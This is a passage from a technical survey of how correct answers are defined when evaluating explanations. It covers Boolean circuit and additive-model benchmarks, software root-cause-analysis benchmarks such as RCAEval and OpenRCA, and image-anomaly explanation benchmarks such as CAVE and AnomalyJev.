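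The paper's worked example has the same problem. It replaces a NAND gate in C17 with an AND gate, sets inputs 2 to 5 to 0, and gives input 5 as the calculated explanation for the second output. Flipping input 5 changes that output in both the original and the faulty circuit, so the two still disagree. Flipping input 2 makes them agree. In seven of the 16 faulty circuits, every row is anomalous, so no input affects whether a row is anomalous. The benchmark still has answers for these rows because its answers explain the outputs rather than the anomalies.

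Working through the circuit one gate at a time can also give an answer that contradicts the definition of influence. If inputs 2 to 5 of the same faulty circuit are all 1, the published algorithm returns inputs 3 and 4. Yet flipping either or both leaves the output unchanged, because they feed a gate that connects to two later gates, and the effects cancel out.

*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) instead defines the correct answer by each input's degree of responsibility. This is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs you would have to flip before flipping this one changed the output. The circuit benchmark treats all three inputs in the alarm's first row alike, but their degrees of responsibility differ. Pressing button C is enough to change the output, so C has a responsibility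 of 1. Closing guard A changes the output only if guard B is closed too, so A and B each have a responsibility of 1/2.

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues object to an older definition, which counts an input only if flipping it alone changes the output of the gate it feeds. In "true OR true", flipping either input alone changes nothing, so neither would count, but they argue that both matter. The circuit algorithm also counts both, because it then flips the two inputs together. Influence is therefore one of several reasonable definitions of the correct explanation, and a method can score lower because it uses a different one.

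### Models that are sums of known terms

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, derive the answer from the formula of a model. They use models that add up separate terms, so that each term's value is its exact contribution to the output. For example:

F = 3x₁ + x₂² + x₃x₄

If the four features are 2, 3, 4 and 5, the terms are 6, 9 and 20, and the output is 35. An explanation should give x₁ a score of 6 and x₂ a score of 9. The formula does not determine how to divide the 20 between x₃ and x₄, so Carmichael and Scheirer add the explanation's scores for those two features and compare the total with 20. This comparison is lenient, since scores of 19 and 1 would pass just as 10 and 10 would.

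Carmichael and Scheirer also convert the scores to a common scale. SHAP measures each contribution relative to its average. If x₁ averages 1, its term averages 3, so SHAP should return 3 instead of 6. They therefore add the average back. LIME returns the slopes of a linear model fitted to rescaled data, so they undo the rescaling and multiply each slope by the feature's value.

The table shows the average error, measured as cosine distance, on some of the real datasets. An error of 0 means the scores are in the right proportions, and 1 means they are unrelated to the true contributions. MAPLE fits a linear model to similar cases, and PDP averages the model's output while varying one feature.

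| Data and type of additive model | SHAP | LIME | MAPLE | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO loans, smooth curves | 0.003 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| FICO loans, neural network | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| Criminal justice, smooth curves | 0.000 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| Criminal justice, neural network | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.049 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

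SHAP's near-perfect results are less surprising when no two features share a term. A feature's exact SHAP score is then its term minus that term's average, so adding the average back gives the right answer. In that case, the test mainly measures how accurately the software estimates SHAP scores.

Terms that combine features are a harder test. Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 random formulas with up to 1,024 features, and every method's errors grew as the formulas included more features and more complicated combinations of them. On one formula with only two features, SHAP's average error was 0.49. LIME failed to produce explanations for 61% of the formulas, and SHAP failed for 9%. Among the formulas with many features, LIME explained only the simpler ones, which made its average error misleadingly low.

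SHAPR, a version of SHAP designed for correlated features, did worse than ordinary SHAP. On real data this may be partly because SHAPR shares credit among correlated features, while the correct answer depends only on the formula. But the features in the random formulas were independent, so correlation can't explain its poor results there.

### The same loans with the opposite result

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) also tested LIME and SHAP on the FICO loans, and LIME scored much higher than SHAP. The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. The paper used the six agreement measures of Krishna and colleagues, but to compare each explanation with a ground truth instead of with another explanation.

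Feature agreement counts all the shared top features. Rank agreement counts only those in the same position, sign agreement only those with the same direction, and signed rank agreement only those that match in both. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of features that are in the right order.

| Method | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Rank correlation | Pairwise rank agreement |
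|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| SHAP | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The plain gradient measures the model's sensitivity to each feature. In a logistic regression it is proportional to the coefficients, so the gradient's perfect score indicates that the coefficients were the ground truth. LIME also returns slopes, but SHAP returns contributions. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gave the same rank correlation as SHAP.

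The invented credit model from the FinRegLab section shows why this matters. Ranked by coefficient, missed payments come first (4 points each) and credit use comes last (0.3 points for each percent). But the applicant had used 80% of the limit and missed only 3 payments, so credit use contributed 24 points and missed payments 12. Both rankings follow exactly from the formula. The two studies also used different models, but the main reason SHAP nearly always wins in one and does little better than chance in the other is probably that they define the correct answer differently.

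Even the sign of a feature's effect can depend on a convention. On OpenXAI's public leaderboard, the plain gradient still has a rank correlation of 1 on these loans, but its sign agreement is only 0.47, possibly because a feature that raises the chance of repayment lowers the chance of default. The sign would then depend on which outcome the explanation covers.

### Ground truth about the data and about the model

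Agarwal and colleagues also describe how a correct explanation of a model can fail a test based on the data. Suppose a researcher generates labels that depend only on features A and B, but C closely follows A and D closely follows B. A model trained on these data may use C and D instead and still be accurate. An explanation that names C and D would then describe the model correctly but fail the test, because the labels were generated from A and B.

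Carmichael and Scheirer's answers describe the model, so they remain exact even if it predicts badly. The researchers did not test the model on new data. The circuit answers describe how the faulty circuit produces its outputs. They also describe the detector, but only because it copies the truth table. An autoencoder trained on part of the table might learn a shortcut, and a faithful explanation of that shortcut would then score lower.

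Agarwal and colleagues tried to make the two kinds of ground truth match by generating data in well-separated clusters with independent features. They proved that any accurate model of such data will rely on the intended features, but their approach works only because it removes the correlations that real tables contain.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

The choice of definition affects recent benchmarks too. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues trained neural networks to compute random logical formulas with perfect accuracy and compared explanations with the degree of responsibility. They kept the 12 inputs of older tests by Tritscher and others. The tables for those older tests, on the University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* page, contain all 4,096 input combinations. On formulas of ten variables that included NOT and XOR (true when exactly one input is true), Kernel SHAP had the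 second-largest error of seven methods. B-ReX, which the team had designed to estimate responsibility, had the smallest.

Kernel SHAP had been one of the two best methods on the circuits. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues defined the correct answer differently, and they also ran Kernel SHAP with default settings. On one formula with three variables, it ranked exactly the right features highest in 3% of cases, compared with 40% for another method that estimates the same scores, so much of its error probably came from poor estimation.

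*AGOP-IxG* generates data with 20 features, only five of which matter in its linear task. The correct scores for that task come directly from the formula. For the other tasks, the researchers calculate the correct scores by multiplying each feature's value by the slope of the true function. Their proposed method refines the technique of multiplying the input by the gradient, so it closely resembles the calculation that produces the correct scores.

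*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* explicitly uses ground truth about the model. In its test on tables, three features take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The researchers lower one feature by a single step and record how much the network's output changes. The altered record is always valid, which avoids the impossible applicants of the FinRegLab tests. But such a small step measures only local sensitivity. If the network is very confident about a case, the correct score will be close to zero for every feature, even the one that mattered most to the decision.

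*XAI-Units* (2025) builds models with known formulas and calculates contributions relative to a reference input, so changing the reference changes the answers. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing explanation methods by choices such as the reference input and what counts as an absent feature.

### From truth tables to real anomalies

Good scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that a method explains real anomalies well. A truth table contains every combination of inputs once, so the inputs are independent. Changing one always gives another valid row, which isn't true of the clinic's table. Without added columns, anomalies also make up between 53% and 100% of the rows, compared with 0.17% of the card payments mentioned earlier. And an engineer investigating a new anomaly does not have the formula that produced it.

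Bad scores may be more informative than good ones. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method that fails on simple additive models should not be trusted on ordinary neural networks, which combine features in more complicated ways. This is reasonable if the method was meant to calculate the same thing as the benchmark. In the OpenXAI test, SHAP apparently was not.

The circuit answers also leave out the part that needs repair. The Ben-Gurion team treats finding the faulty gate as a separate diagnosis problem and looks only for inputs. In the alarm circuit, one wrong gate produces four anomalous rows with four different answers, none of which includes the gate. An electrician given the answer {B, C} would inspect a guard and a button that both work.

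## Software failures with a known root cause

When a website breaks down, its engineers need to know which part to repair. Benchmarks for root cause analysis (RCA) test whether a method can name the component where an anomaly in a software system began. Some also test whether it can identify what went wrong there and when. As with Exathlon, researchers usually cause the faults themselves, but here they record which component they disturbed, and that component is the correct answer.

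Most of these systems consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job, such as managing a shopping cart, and call one another over a network. A fault in one service can slow down or break others. Researchers record up to three kinds of data. Metrics are repeated measurements of quantities such as CPU use, logs are time-stamped messages, and traces record which service called which and how long each call took.

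### What three benchmarks contain

*RCAEval* (Pham, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) injects faults into two demonstration online shops (Online Boutique and Sock Shop) and a demonstration ticket-booking site (Train Ticket). *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns failure records from three company systems into questions for language models. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the existing benchmarks as too easy and introduces a harder one built on Train Ticket.

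| | RCAEval | OpenRCA | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | applications with 12, 15 and 64 services | a telecom database system, a bank and an online market | one application with 50 services |
| Failures | 735 | 335 | 1,430 |
| Faults | 11 types, such as a CPU hog, network delay or a missing function call | 5 to 15 possible reasons per system | 25 types, including network, resource and code faults |
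| Data | metrics; also logs, and usually traces, for 360 failures | metrics and traces; logs for two systems | metrics, logs and traces |
| Correct answer | the faulty service, and the metric or log that points to it | component, start time and reason, or whichever of these the question asks for | the faulty service, with finer labels down to a single function |
| Score | top-k accuracy | all or nothing | top-k accuracy |

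Top-k accuracy applies to methods that return a ranked list of suspects. For failures with one root cause, it is

AC@k = (failures whose root cause is among the first k suspects) / (all failures)

Suppose a method ranks the true cause first, third, second and seventh in four failures. Its top-1 accuracy is 0.25, because it ranked the true cause first in only one of the four. Its top-3 and top-5 accuracies are both 0.75. RCAEval also uses Avg@5, the average of the top-k accuracies for k from 1 to 5, which here is (0.25 + 0.50 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75)/5 = 0.60.

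The choice of k can change whether a method looks useful. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, reran published methods on public benchmarks. On the 90 Online Boutique failures in RCAEval's second dataset, a statistical method called BARO had a top-1 accuracy of 0.14 and a top-3 accuracy of 0.88. It ranked the database's disk activity first in 77 of the 90 failures, whatever the fault. BARO would be useful to an engineer who always checked three suspects but would usually mislead one who trusted the first.

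Guessing can also score well when k is large. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that RCAEval's faults affect only five services in each system. Someone who knew which five could pick one at random and be right 20% of the time, or list all five every time and get perfect top-5 accuracy.

OpenRCA's rule is stricter. An answer earns one point if every requested element is right, with the start time correct to within a minute, and zero otherwise. Anything else in the answer isn't scored. For one bank failure, the only requested element was the component. A language model answered that the server Tomcat01 had lost network packets. The recorded reason was network latency, but the answer got full marks because Tomcat01 was the right server.

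### One failure, from fault to score

Bi and colleagues follow a failure in an online shop from start to finish. The failure comes from one of 103 drills in which engineers deliberately broke a system.

1. The network address of the inventory service stops leading to any running copy of the program.
2. Inventory normally receives about 1,450 requests a minute. The number soon drops to zero. The service reports no errors, because it has no requests to fail.
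3. The cart service can no longer reach inventory. Its error rate rises from 1.7% to 32.5%, and the log line "Connection refused (inventory:9090)" appears 609 times, up from 43 before the fault.
4. The errors spread from the cart to the pages that shoppers see.

The correct answer is "inventory". Bi and colleagues gave the same data to several methods that use a language model, here GPT-6 Luna:

| Method | How it investigated | First suspect | Top-1 score |
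|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | one call to the model, with evidence that fixed rules had selected | inventory | 1 |
| SQL agent | the model wrote its own database queries | inventory | 1 |
| FoA | a set procedure that, in this case, had no step for reading logs | cart | 0 |
| mABC | followed the chain of calls inwards from the website | cart | 0 |

The log line that names the inventory service never reached FoA. mABC inspected the calls that each service received, so it could not detect a service that had stopped receiving any. NSigma, a statistical method, searches for metrics that have risen, so it ranked inventory's collapsing request count 372nd out of 373.

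The answer "cart" scores zero because RCA benchmarks, like the SHAD labels for the storage cluster, give credit only for the cause. The cart was behaving abnormally, so the answer describes the anomaly correctly, but it doesn't give the cause, just as "the index is high" doesn't in the clinic example.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

When Xu and colleagues introduced OpenRCA, the best language model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.3% of the failures. No model correctly answered a question that asked for all three elements. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page now lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%.

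Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, cite slightly higher results for RCAFlow, an agent that follows workflows based on troubleshooting documents. It solved 40% of the bank failures, 34% of the market failures and 47% of the telecom failures, or about 39% overall. Without its knowledge base, it solved only 10% to 16% of the failures in each system. Gopal and Krishnan's own experiment also suggests that knowledge of the system matters. They used one installation of the market system to derive rules for recognising faults, then gave those rules to a language model diagnosing a second installation. The model's share of fully correct answers rose from 14% to 36%.

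Newer benchmarks have produced a wide range of scores. In May 2026, the leading models all scored below 50% on Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), which asks them to diagnose incidents in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services. In October, Bi and colleagues published a comparison on 90 failures from eight public datasets, including RCAEval and OpenRCA:

| Kind of method | Failures in which the first suspect was right |
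|---|---|
| Language model with no set procedure | 65–77% |
| Published language-model agents with partly fixed procedures | 16–53% |
| Statistical and causal methods | 6–39% |
| Random choice | 5.5% |

The language-model figures are averages over up to three mid-priced models. The best single run, with the more capable GPT-6.1 Sol and the coding agent Codex, reached 88.9%. These scores are not directly comparable with OpenRCA's, because Bi and colleagues asked only for the component and removed failures that left no evidence in the data. On the 14 failures they took from OpenRCA, Codex averaged 65.5%.

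Software details can change the scores of older methods as much as the choice of method does. RCAEval supplies two tables of metrics for each Sock Shop failure in its first dataset, one raw and one reduced. Hu and colleagues found that BARO's top-1 accuracy was 0.85 with the reduced table and 0.20 with the raw one, which the published program reads by default. Another method, CausalRCA, returned the columns in the order of the input file when run with a newer version of one software library. It gave no error message, so a researcher would have scored that order as a diagnosis.

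### When counting alerts is enough

Fang and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple program, SimpleRCA, to test how hard the existing benchmarks were. It raises an alert when a metric goes above its usual range, when a service's slow requests take several times longer than before, or when error messages become much more frequent. It then names the service with the most alerts.

SimpleRCA had a higher top-1 accuracy than the published method it was up against on seven of eleven datasets. It scored 0.93 against 0.87 for Nezha on Nezha's own Train Ticket data, for example. But the other six wins were all over BARO, which reads only metrics, while SimpleRCA also reads logs and traces where they exist. Hu and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison on RCAEval's second dataset. They include CIRCA, a causal method, and CD-1min, a simple rule that flags large rises in a metric and picks the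 component with the largest relative change:

| Application | BARO | CIRCA | SimpleRCA | CD-1min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Boutique | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Sock Shop | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Train Ticket | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

CIRCA beats SimpleRCA on two of the three applications, so SimpleRCA beats BARO partly because BARO is a weak baseline there. But CD-1min beats CIRCA on all three, which supports the broader claim that a simple rule can match elaborate methods. A simple rule does not always match them, since CD-1min scored 0.28 on Train Ticket in RCAEval's first dataset and BARO scored 0.56. Someone with a new system would also have to pick a simple rule without knowing which one would work.

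To explain SimpleRCA's success, Fang and colleagues sorted 737 failures by where strong symptoms appeared, such as a metric at twice its normal average. In 68% of failures, only the service with the injected fault had strong symptoms. In 18%, no service did. In the remaining 14%, another service had stronger symptoms than the faulty one, as the cart did in the inventory failure. On the two Nezha datasets, the faulty service was the only one with strong symptoms in 93% and 91% of failures, and SimpleRCA's top-1 accuracy was also 0.93 and 0.91.

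If the service at fault is nearly always the most abnormal one, a method can score high just by finding the most abnormal service, whether or not it can trace an effect back to its cause. Bi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. NSigma found the source of 62% of failures caused by overloaded resources, which usually show up in the faulty component's own metrics. For errors, outages, configuration faults and network breaks, it found the source of only 15%, compared with 67% for the language models that chose their own queries.

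Fang and colleagues classified symptoms with thresholds much like SimpleRCA's, so their analysis may have missed subtler evidence in some failures without strong symptoms. Eadro, a method that learns from past failures, scored 0.99 on a dataset where a quarter of the failures had no strong symptoms. However, Fang and colleagues attribute Eadro's high accuracy largely to overlap between its training and test data, so the score does not prove that the subtler evidence exists.

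On their harder benchmark, eleven published methods averaged 0.21 in top-1 accuracy, and the best reached 0.37. Fang and colleagues conclude that simple rules cannot handle these failures, because SimpleRCA scored only 0.28. But that was better than seven of the eleven published methods, though three of those were tested on only a fifth of the data. SimpleRCA also had the highest top-5 accuracy of any method, at 0.80. The new failures are clearly harder to diagnose, but these results do not yet show that elaborate methods are generally better.

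### Whether the injected fault is the right answer

Scoring against the injected fault assumes that the fault caused the anomaly, which Fang and colleagues found is often false. Of the 9,152 faults they injected, 84.4% had no effect that a user could notice. These included nearly all their attempts to overload a processor or fill up memory. Weak faults did not disturb the service, and the operating system often stopped the programs causing strong ones. Many faults in the code had no effect because no request reached the altered function.

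Bi and colleagues screened 542 failures from public datasets and found no evidence of the fault in 56 of them. Fang and colleagues kept only the 1,430 faults that made requests fail or slowed them down noticeably. This filter removes faults that leave no trace, but it favours those with obvious effects. For example, aborting requests between services affected users every time, so such faults easily pass the filter. They acknowledge that the filter also discards real but subtle degradation, which a method could be right to report.

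OpenRCA's filter may remove some of the most instructive failures. Three engineers checked 412 records and kept 335. They dropped failures in which the faulty component showed no clear anomaly, even if components that depended on it did, because nobody could establish the exact cause from such data. This makes the answers more trustworthy, but it leaves out failures that are visible only in other components, which engineers would especially want help with.

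The recorded component may also be only one of several reasonable answers. When a fault affected a whole computer, the language-model agents that Bi and colleagues tested mentioned the right computer in 85% to 90% of runs, but they mostly blamed a program running on it. Those answers lose credit under top-1 scoring, though an engineer who read the full report might still find the problem. In another case, a second computer had an unlabelled burst of activity. A method that reported the burst would score zero even though the anomaly was real.

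Production failures may differ from injected ones. Nezha's version of Train Ticket received about one request every eight seconds, far too few to cause the congestion seen on a busy site. Fang and colleagues raised the average to 16 requests a second. Each RCAEval dataset contains equal numbers of each fault type, which makes comparison easier but is unlikely to match how often those faults occur in practice. Most benchmarks also inject one fault at a time, so they can't test failures that need two causes, such as one caused by a traffic surge while a backup server is down.

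The records in OpenRCA come from a series of public contests and cover systems that belonged to companies. Xu and colleagues describe the failures as real-world ones, but Bi and colleagues describe the faults in all their sources, including OpenRCA, as injected by testing tools, by contest organisers or in drills. A model's OpenRCA score is therefore evidence of how well it diagnoses deliberate faults in real systems, and only indirect evidence of how well it diagnoses failures that arise on their own.

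### Explanations that a component name cannot score

Unlike Exathlon, these datasets record the location of the fault behind each of more than 2,000 failures. RCAEval also records which metric or log points to the cause. For a CPU hog, this is the CPU use of the affected service. A researcher can therefore evaluate a method's feature scores by checking how high they rank that metric. However, the method gets no credit for choosing a different metric that is just as informative.

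Other forms of explanation lose most of their content in scoring. A rule such as "the cart's error rate is above 5%" is reduced to the word "cart", so its threshold doesn't matter. A written explanation of the inventory failure might describe the broken address, the refused connections and the errors on the website, but it would get the same mark as the word "inventory" alone, even if that word were a lucky guess.

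For *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded the path from the injected fault to the symptoms users saw in 500 failures, checking each step from cause to effect. On average, eleven language models named at least one correct service in 76.0% of failures, but connected it to the symptoms by a verified path in only 61.5%. About a fifth of the diagnoses that named a correct service therefore lacked a sound explanation. The models identified the exact set of root causes in only 20.7% of failures.

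*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 common reasoning mistakes and uses a language model to find them in the written reasoning of six other models. This method can assess free text, but it depends on the marking model's judgment.

*Executable Ground Truth*, by Dhatri C and Yashwanth, grades an agent's repair instead of its written explanation. The agent reads the logs and edits the faulty program, and an automatic test then reruns the failure to check whether the repair works. Three models fixed all five incidents, and three others fixed one each. A working repair is good evidence that the agent found the fault, but five incidents are too few to rank the models that fixed them all. The method also requires a system that researchers can safely repair and restart, which rules out most anomalies in medical records or card payments.

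RCA benchmarks also don't measure fidelity, because they start from a known failure rather than a detector's decision. Every case has a root cause, so the benchmarks can't score an explanation of a false alarm, where the correct answer is that nothing broke.

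## Written explanations of image anomalies, checked against human annotation

Root cause benchmarks score only the component named in a written explanation. Researchers can check more of the explanation when the anomaly is in a photograph, because people can see, outline and describe the defect.

MVTec AD, the dataset most researchers use for this, has 5,354 photographs of ten kinds of object and five textures. The survey *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023) reports that they include 73 types of defect. *Variational Autoencoder for Anomaly Detection* (2024) points out that the dataset's creators made the defects by hand. They therefore knew what they had done to each item, but the masks mentioned earlier show only where the defects are.

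### What a mask can score

*Explainable Deep Few-shot Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks* (Pang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) used the masks as ground truth for explanations. Its detector scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the alarm. The paper evaluated these scores by pixel-level AUC, the chance that a random pixel inside the mask scores higher than a random pixel outside it. The detector averaged 0.918 over the 15 categories, compared with 0.801 to 0.910 for three other detectors.

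A map can get a high AUC without being precise. Suppose a defect covers 1% of a photograph, and a map highlights a patch ten times that size that contains the defect. The map has an AUC of about 0.95, although nine-tenths of the highlighted pixels lie outside the defect.

The masks also don't show which features the detector relies on, which is how Pang and colleagues define an explanation. If a detector relied on a spurious pattern, a map that faithfully showed this would score lower against the masks.

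Even a perfect anomaly map shows only where something is wrong. A scratch and a stain in the same place could have the same mask. The problem is greater in MVTec LOCO, a later dataset of 3,644 photographs that includes logical anomalies, such as missing or misplaced parts, as well as structural ones, such as dents. In a bag of screws with too few nuts, the nuts themselves are normal, and the anomaly is how many there are.

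### Structural or logical

MVTec LOCO divides anomalies into logical and structural ones, which allows a coarse check of the reason a detector gives. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with five components. Three look for logical anomalies, for example by counting parts, and two look for local damage. The detector divides each component's score by a level that only about 1% of normal photographs exceed, so a result above 1 is unusual for a normal photograph. It then labels the anomaly logical or structural, depending on which group of components exceeded 1 by more.

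This label matched the recorded type for 73.8% of anomalies, averaged over the five products. The match rate was 81.5% for breakfast boxes but 52.9% for pushpins, little better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The label comes directly from the detector's own scores, so comparing it with the recorded type tests whether the explanations are correct, though the team presents the result as evidence that they are faithful to the detector. For logical anomalies, the detector also gives a more specific reason, such as "label: 0 vs. 2" for a bottle with both labels missing. The team illustrates these counts with examples but does not score them. In one failure, the detector found different numbers of nuts in two normal bags with identical contents, so at least one count was wrong.

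### CAVE: what is wrong, why, and how it happened

*CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes written answers collected from people. It contains 361 images from Reddit forums about confusing, irritating or unsafe situations. Of these, 52 are normal and 309 show anomalies, 334 in total, with at most three in one image.

Five crowd workers first looked at each image, said whether anything was anomalous and described it. Expert annotators then merged the descriptions, removed invalid ones and drew a box around each anomaly. They also wrote the answers for three tasks. For a birthday cake whose candles give Jermey's age as 292, the answers might be:

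| Task | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | What is anomalous? | The candles show an age of 292. |
| Explanation | Why is it anomalous? | Nobody lives that long. |
| Justification | How might it have happened? | Someone arranged the candles as a joke. |

The first two answers correspond to "the weight is wrong for the height" in the clinic example, and the third to "pounds were entered as kilograms".

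#### Matching descriptions and explanations

Models can describe the same anomaly in different words, so the team used the language model GPT-4o to decide whether two descriptions matched. It compared every human description of an image with every description from the model under test. If people found two anomalies and the model reports three, one of which matches, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and the F1 score is 0.4.

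For the explanation task, the model under test receives the correct description and has to give the reason. GPT-4o then compares that reason with the human one. The table shows some of the results, in percent, with a basic prompt:

| Model | Description (F1) | Explanation (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.2 | 88.0 |
| o1 | 46.0 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.3 | 80.5 |
| InternVL2.5 78B | 36.7 | 83.8 |
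| Llama 3.2 90B | 24.9 | 85.2 |

These models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The gap between the columns is more informative, because it shows that the models could usually explain why something was wrong once they had been told what it was, but often failed to identify it themselves. The second task is also easier because the description gives away much of the answer. A model given the description "the label on the bottle is upside down" can explain the problem with almost no information from the photograph.

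The best description score was 56.6%, from GPT-4o prompted to plan and reason in steps. GPT-4o was also poor at locating anomalies. Only 21.7% of its boxes overlapped the human box by at least 0.10, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

A model loses precision whenever it reports an anomaly that the annotators did not list, which is fair only if the list is complete. Bhagwatkar and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. What counts as normal also depends on the annotators. The team found four anomalies that reflect Western expectations, and GPT-4o flagged all four.

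#### Why justifications have no single right answer

Several events could have produced the same photograph, and the annotators did not know which one had. For an off-centre restaurant sign, the human justification is that a second sign fell before the photograph was taken, while GPT-4o suggested careless installation. Neither explanation can be confirmed from the image.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues therefore had three people compare the model's justifications with the human ones, rather than requiring the two to match. The raters judged the model's as better, similar or worse on plausibility, relevance to the image, and creativity. The test covered 50 anomalies that GPT-4o had found and 50 that it had missed. On average, fewer than seven of its justifications were rated better than the human ones on any criterion.

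The first two criteria can expose bad answers. To explain rubbish on the floor beside a bin, GPT-4o suggested that the bin was full or had not opened properly, which the photograph contradicts. For the cake, it suggested that the candles were in the wrong order and should have read 29 or 92, which would leave one candle unused.

A plausible and relevant explanation can still be false. Creativity is a strange criterion for investigating a fault, since the most likely cause is often dull. Bhagwatkar and colleagues observe that people's more imaginative justifications were sometimes less plausible. The ratings measure how good an explanation sounds to people who have seen the image. That is useful for choosing what to investigate first, but it can't replace the investigation.

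### AnomalyJev: checking each claim

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AnomalyJev*, return to MVTec's factory photographs, where the annotations include the type of defect as well as its mask. They break an explanation into claims and check the ones that the annotations cover:

1. A model looks at a photograph and writes whether there is a defect, what type it is and where.
2. A small language model reads only this text and answers 15 multiple-choice questions about what it claims. One asks whether there is a defect, one asks for its type from a list for that object, and nine ask whether the text places the defect in a particular cell of a 3 by 3 grid.
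3. A program compares the claims with the annotations. The location is right if any claimed cell overlaps the mask.
4. The program calculates scores for faithfulness and completeness.

Faithfulness here means that the claims agree with the annotations, so it measures correctness and not fidelity.

For a photograph with one type of defect, the scores under the published settings are

faithfulness = v × (1 − 0.5 [if w ≥ 1] − 0.25 [if w = 2])

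completeness = v × (0.5 + 0.25c)

where v is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, w is the number of wrong details and c the number of right ones. The only two details that count are type and location.

Suppose a hazelnut has a crack in the top left of the photograph, and a model writes: "Yes, there is a crack at the bottom right, probably because the shelling machine was too tight." The verdict and the type are true. The location is false. The claim about the machine is uncheckable, because the annotations don't record a cause. With one wrong detail and one right one, faithfulness is 0.5 and completeness is 0.75. Other answers about the same hazelnut would score as follows:

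| Answer | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Crack, top left, machine too tight | 1 | 1 |
| Crack, top left, somebody dropped it | 1 | 1 |
| Crack, bottom right, machine too tight | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Cut, bottom right | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "Yes, there is a defect" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "No defect" | 0 | 0 |

The first two answers give conflicting causes, and both get full marks. The fifth shows that the method needs two scores, because an answer with no details can't get any details wrong.

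#### Agreement with two experts

The team collected explanations from 11 models for 40 MVTec photographs, 440 in all. Two experts rated all of them for faithfulness and half of them for completeness. The table gives the rank correlation between several automated scores and the first expert's ratings:

| Method | What it receives besides the explanation | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
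| BERTScore (text similarity) | reference text made from the annotations | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, one-line instruction | photograph | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| AnomalyJev | annotations | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, experts' instructions | photograph and annotations | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, experts' instructions | photograph and annotations | 0.97 | 0.91 |

AnomalyJev performs almost as well as the large models but costs about $0.06 per 1,000 explanations, compared with $8.85 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

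However, the overall correlation makes the task look easier than it is, because half of the 440 explanations concern undamaged products, for which only the verdict matters. A score based on the verdict alone correlated at 0.87 with the experts' faithfulness ratings. On structural defects, AnomalyJev's correlation for faithfulness was 0.72, compared with 0.84 for each of the two large models.

The experts' instructions also resemble the formula. They had to give the lowest rating for a wrong verdict, a slightly higher one if both details were wrong, a middle one if one was wrong, and the highest if every stated detail was right. They were told not to count speculation about causes as an invented detail. Close agreement therefore shows that AnomalyJev can read claims and apply these rules much as a person does, but not that the rules capture what a factory engineer needs from an explanation.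 Both experts also co-wrote the paper.

#### Claims that go unchecked

Wang and colleagues state that the method can't reliably assess claims outside the annotations. These include claims about causes and about the number of anomalies. Explanations from AnomalyGPT, one of the 11 models, often give that number, but the program does not check it. Both experts ranked AnomalyGPT fifth for faithfulness, while AnomalyJev ranked it second. On the full set of 11,586 explanations, AnomalyGPT came first, largely because its standard phrases rarely include checkable errors.

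The grid is another limitation, because a description such as "near the cap" may tell an inspector exactly where to look but does not correspond to a fixed cell. Such descriptions were more common for VisA, a dataset held out of training, and AnomalyJev's correlation for faithfulness fell to 0.87 there, compared with 0.93 for the large models. The grid is also lenient, because an explanation that placed a small defect in all nine cells would count as correct about its location under the published rule.

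Only one expert rated the VisA explanations, so the evidence from new kinds of product is limited. Wang and colleagues recommend checking the method against human ratings before using it in a new field.

### Language models as judges of explanations

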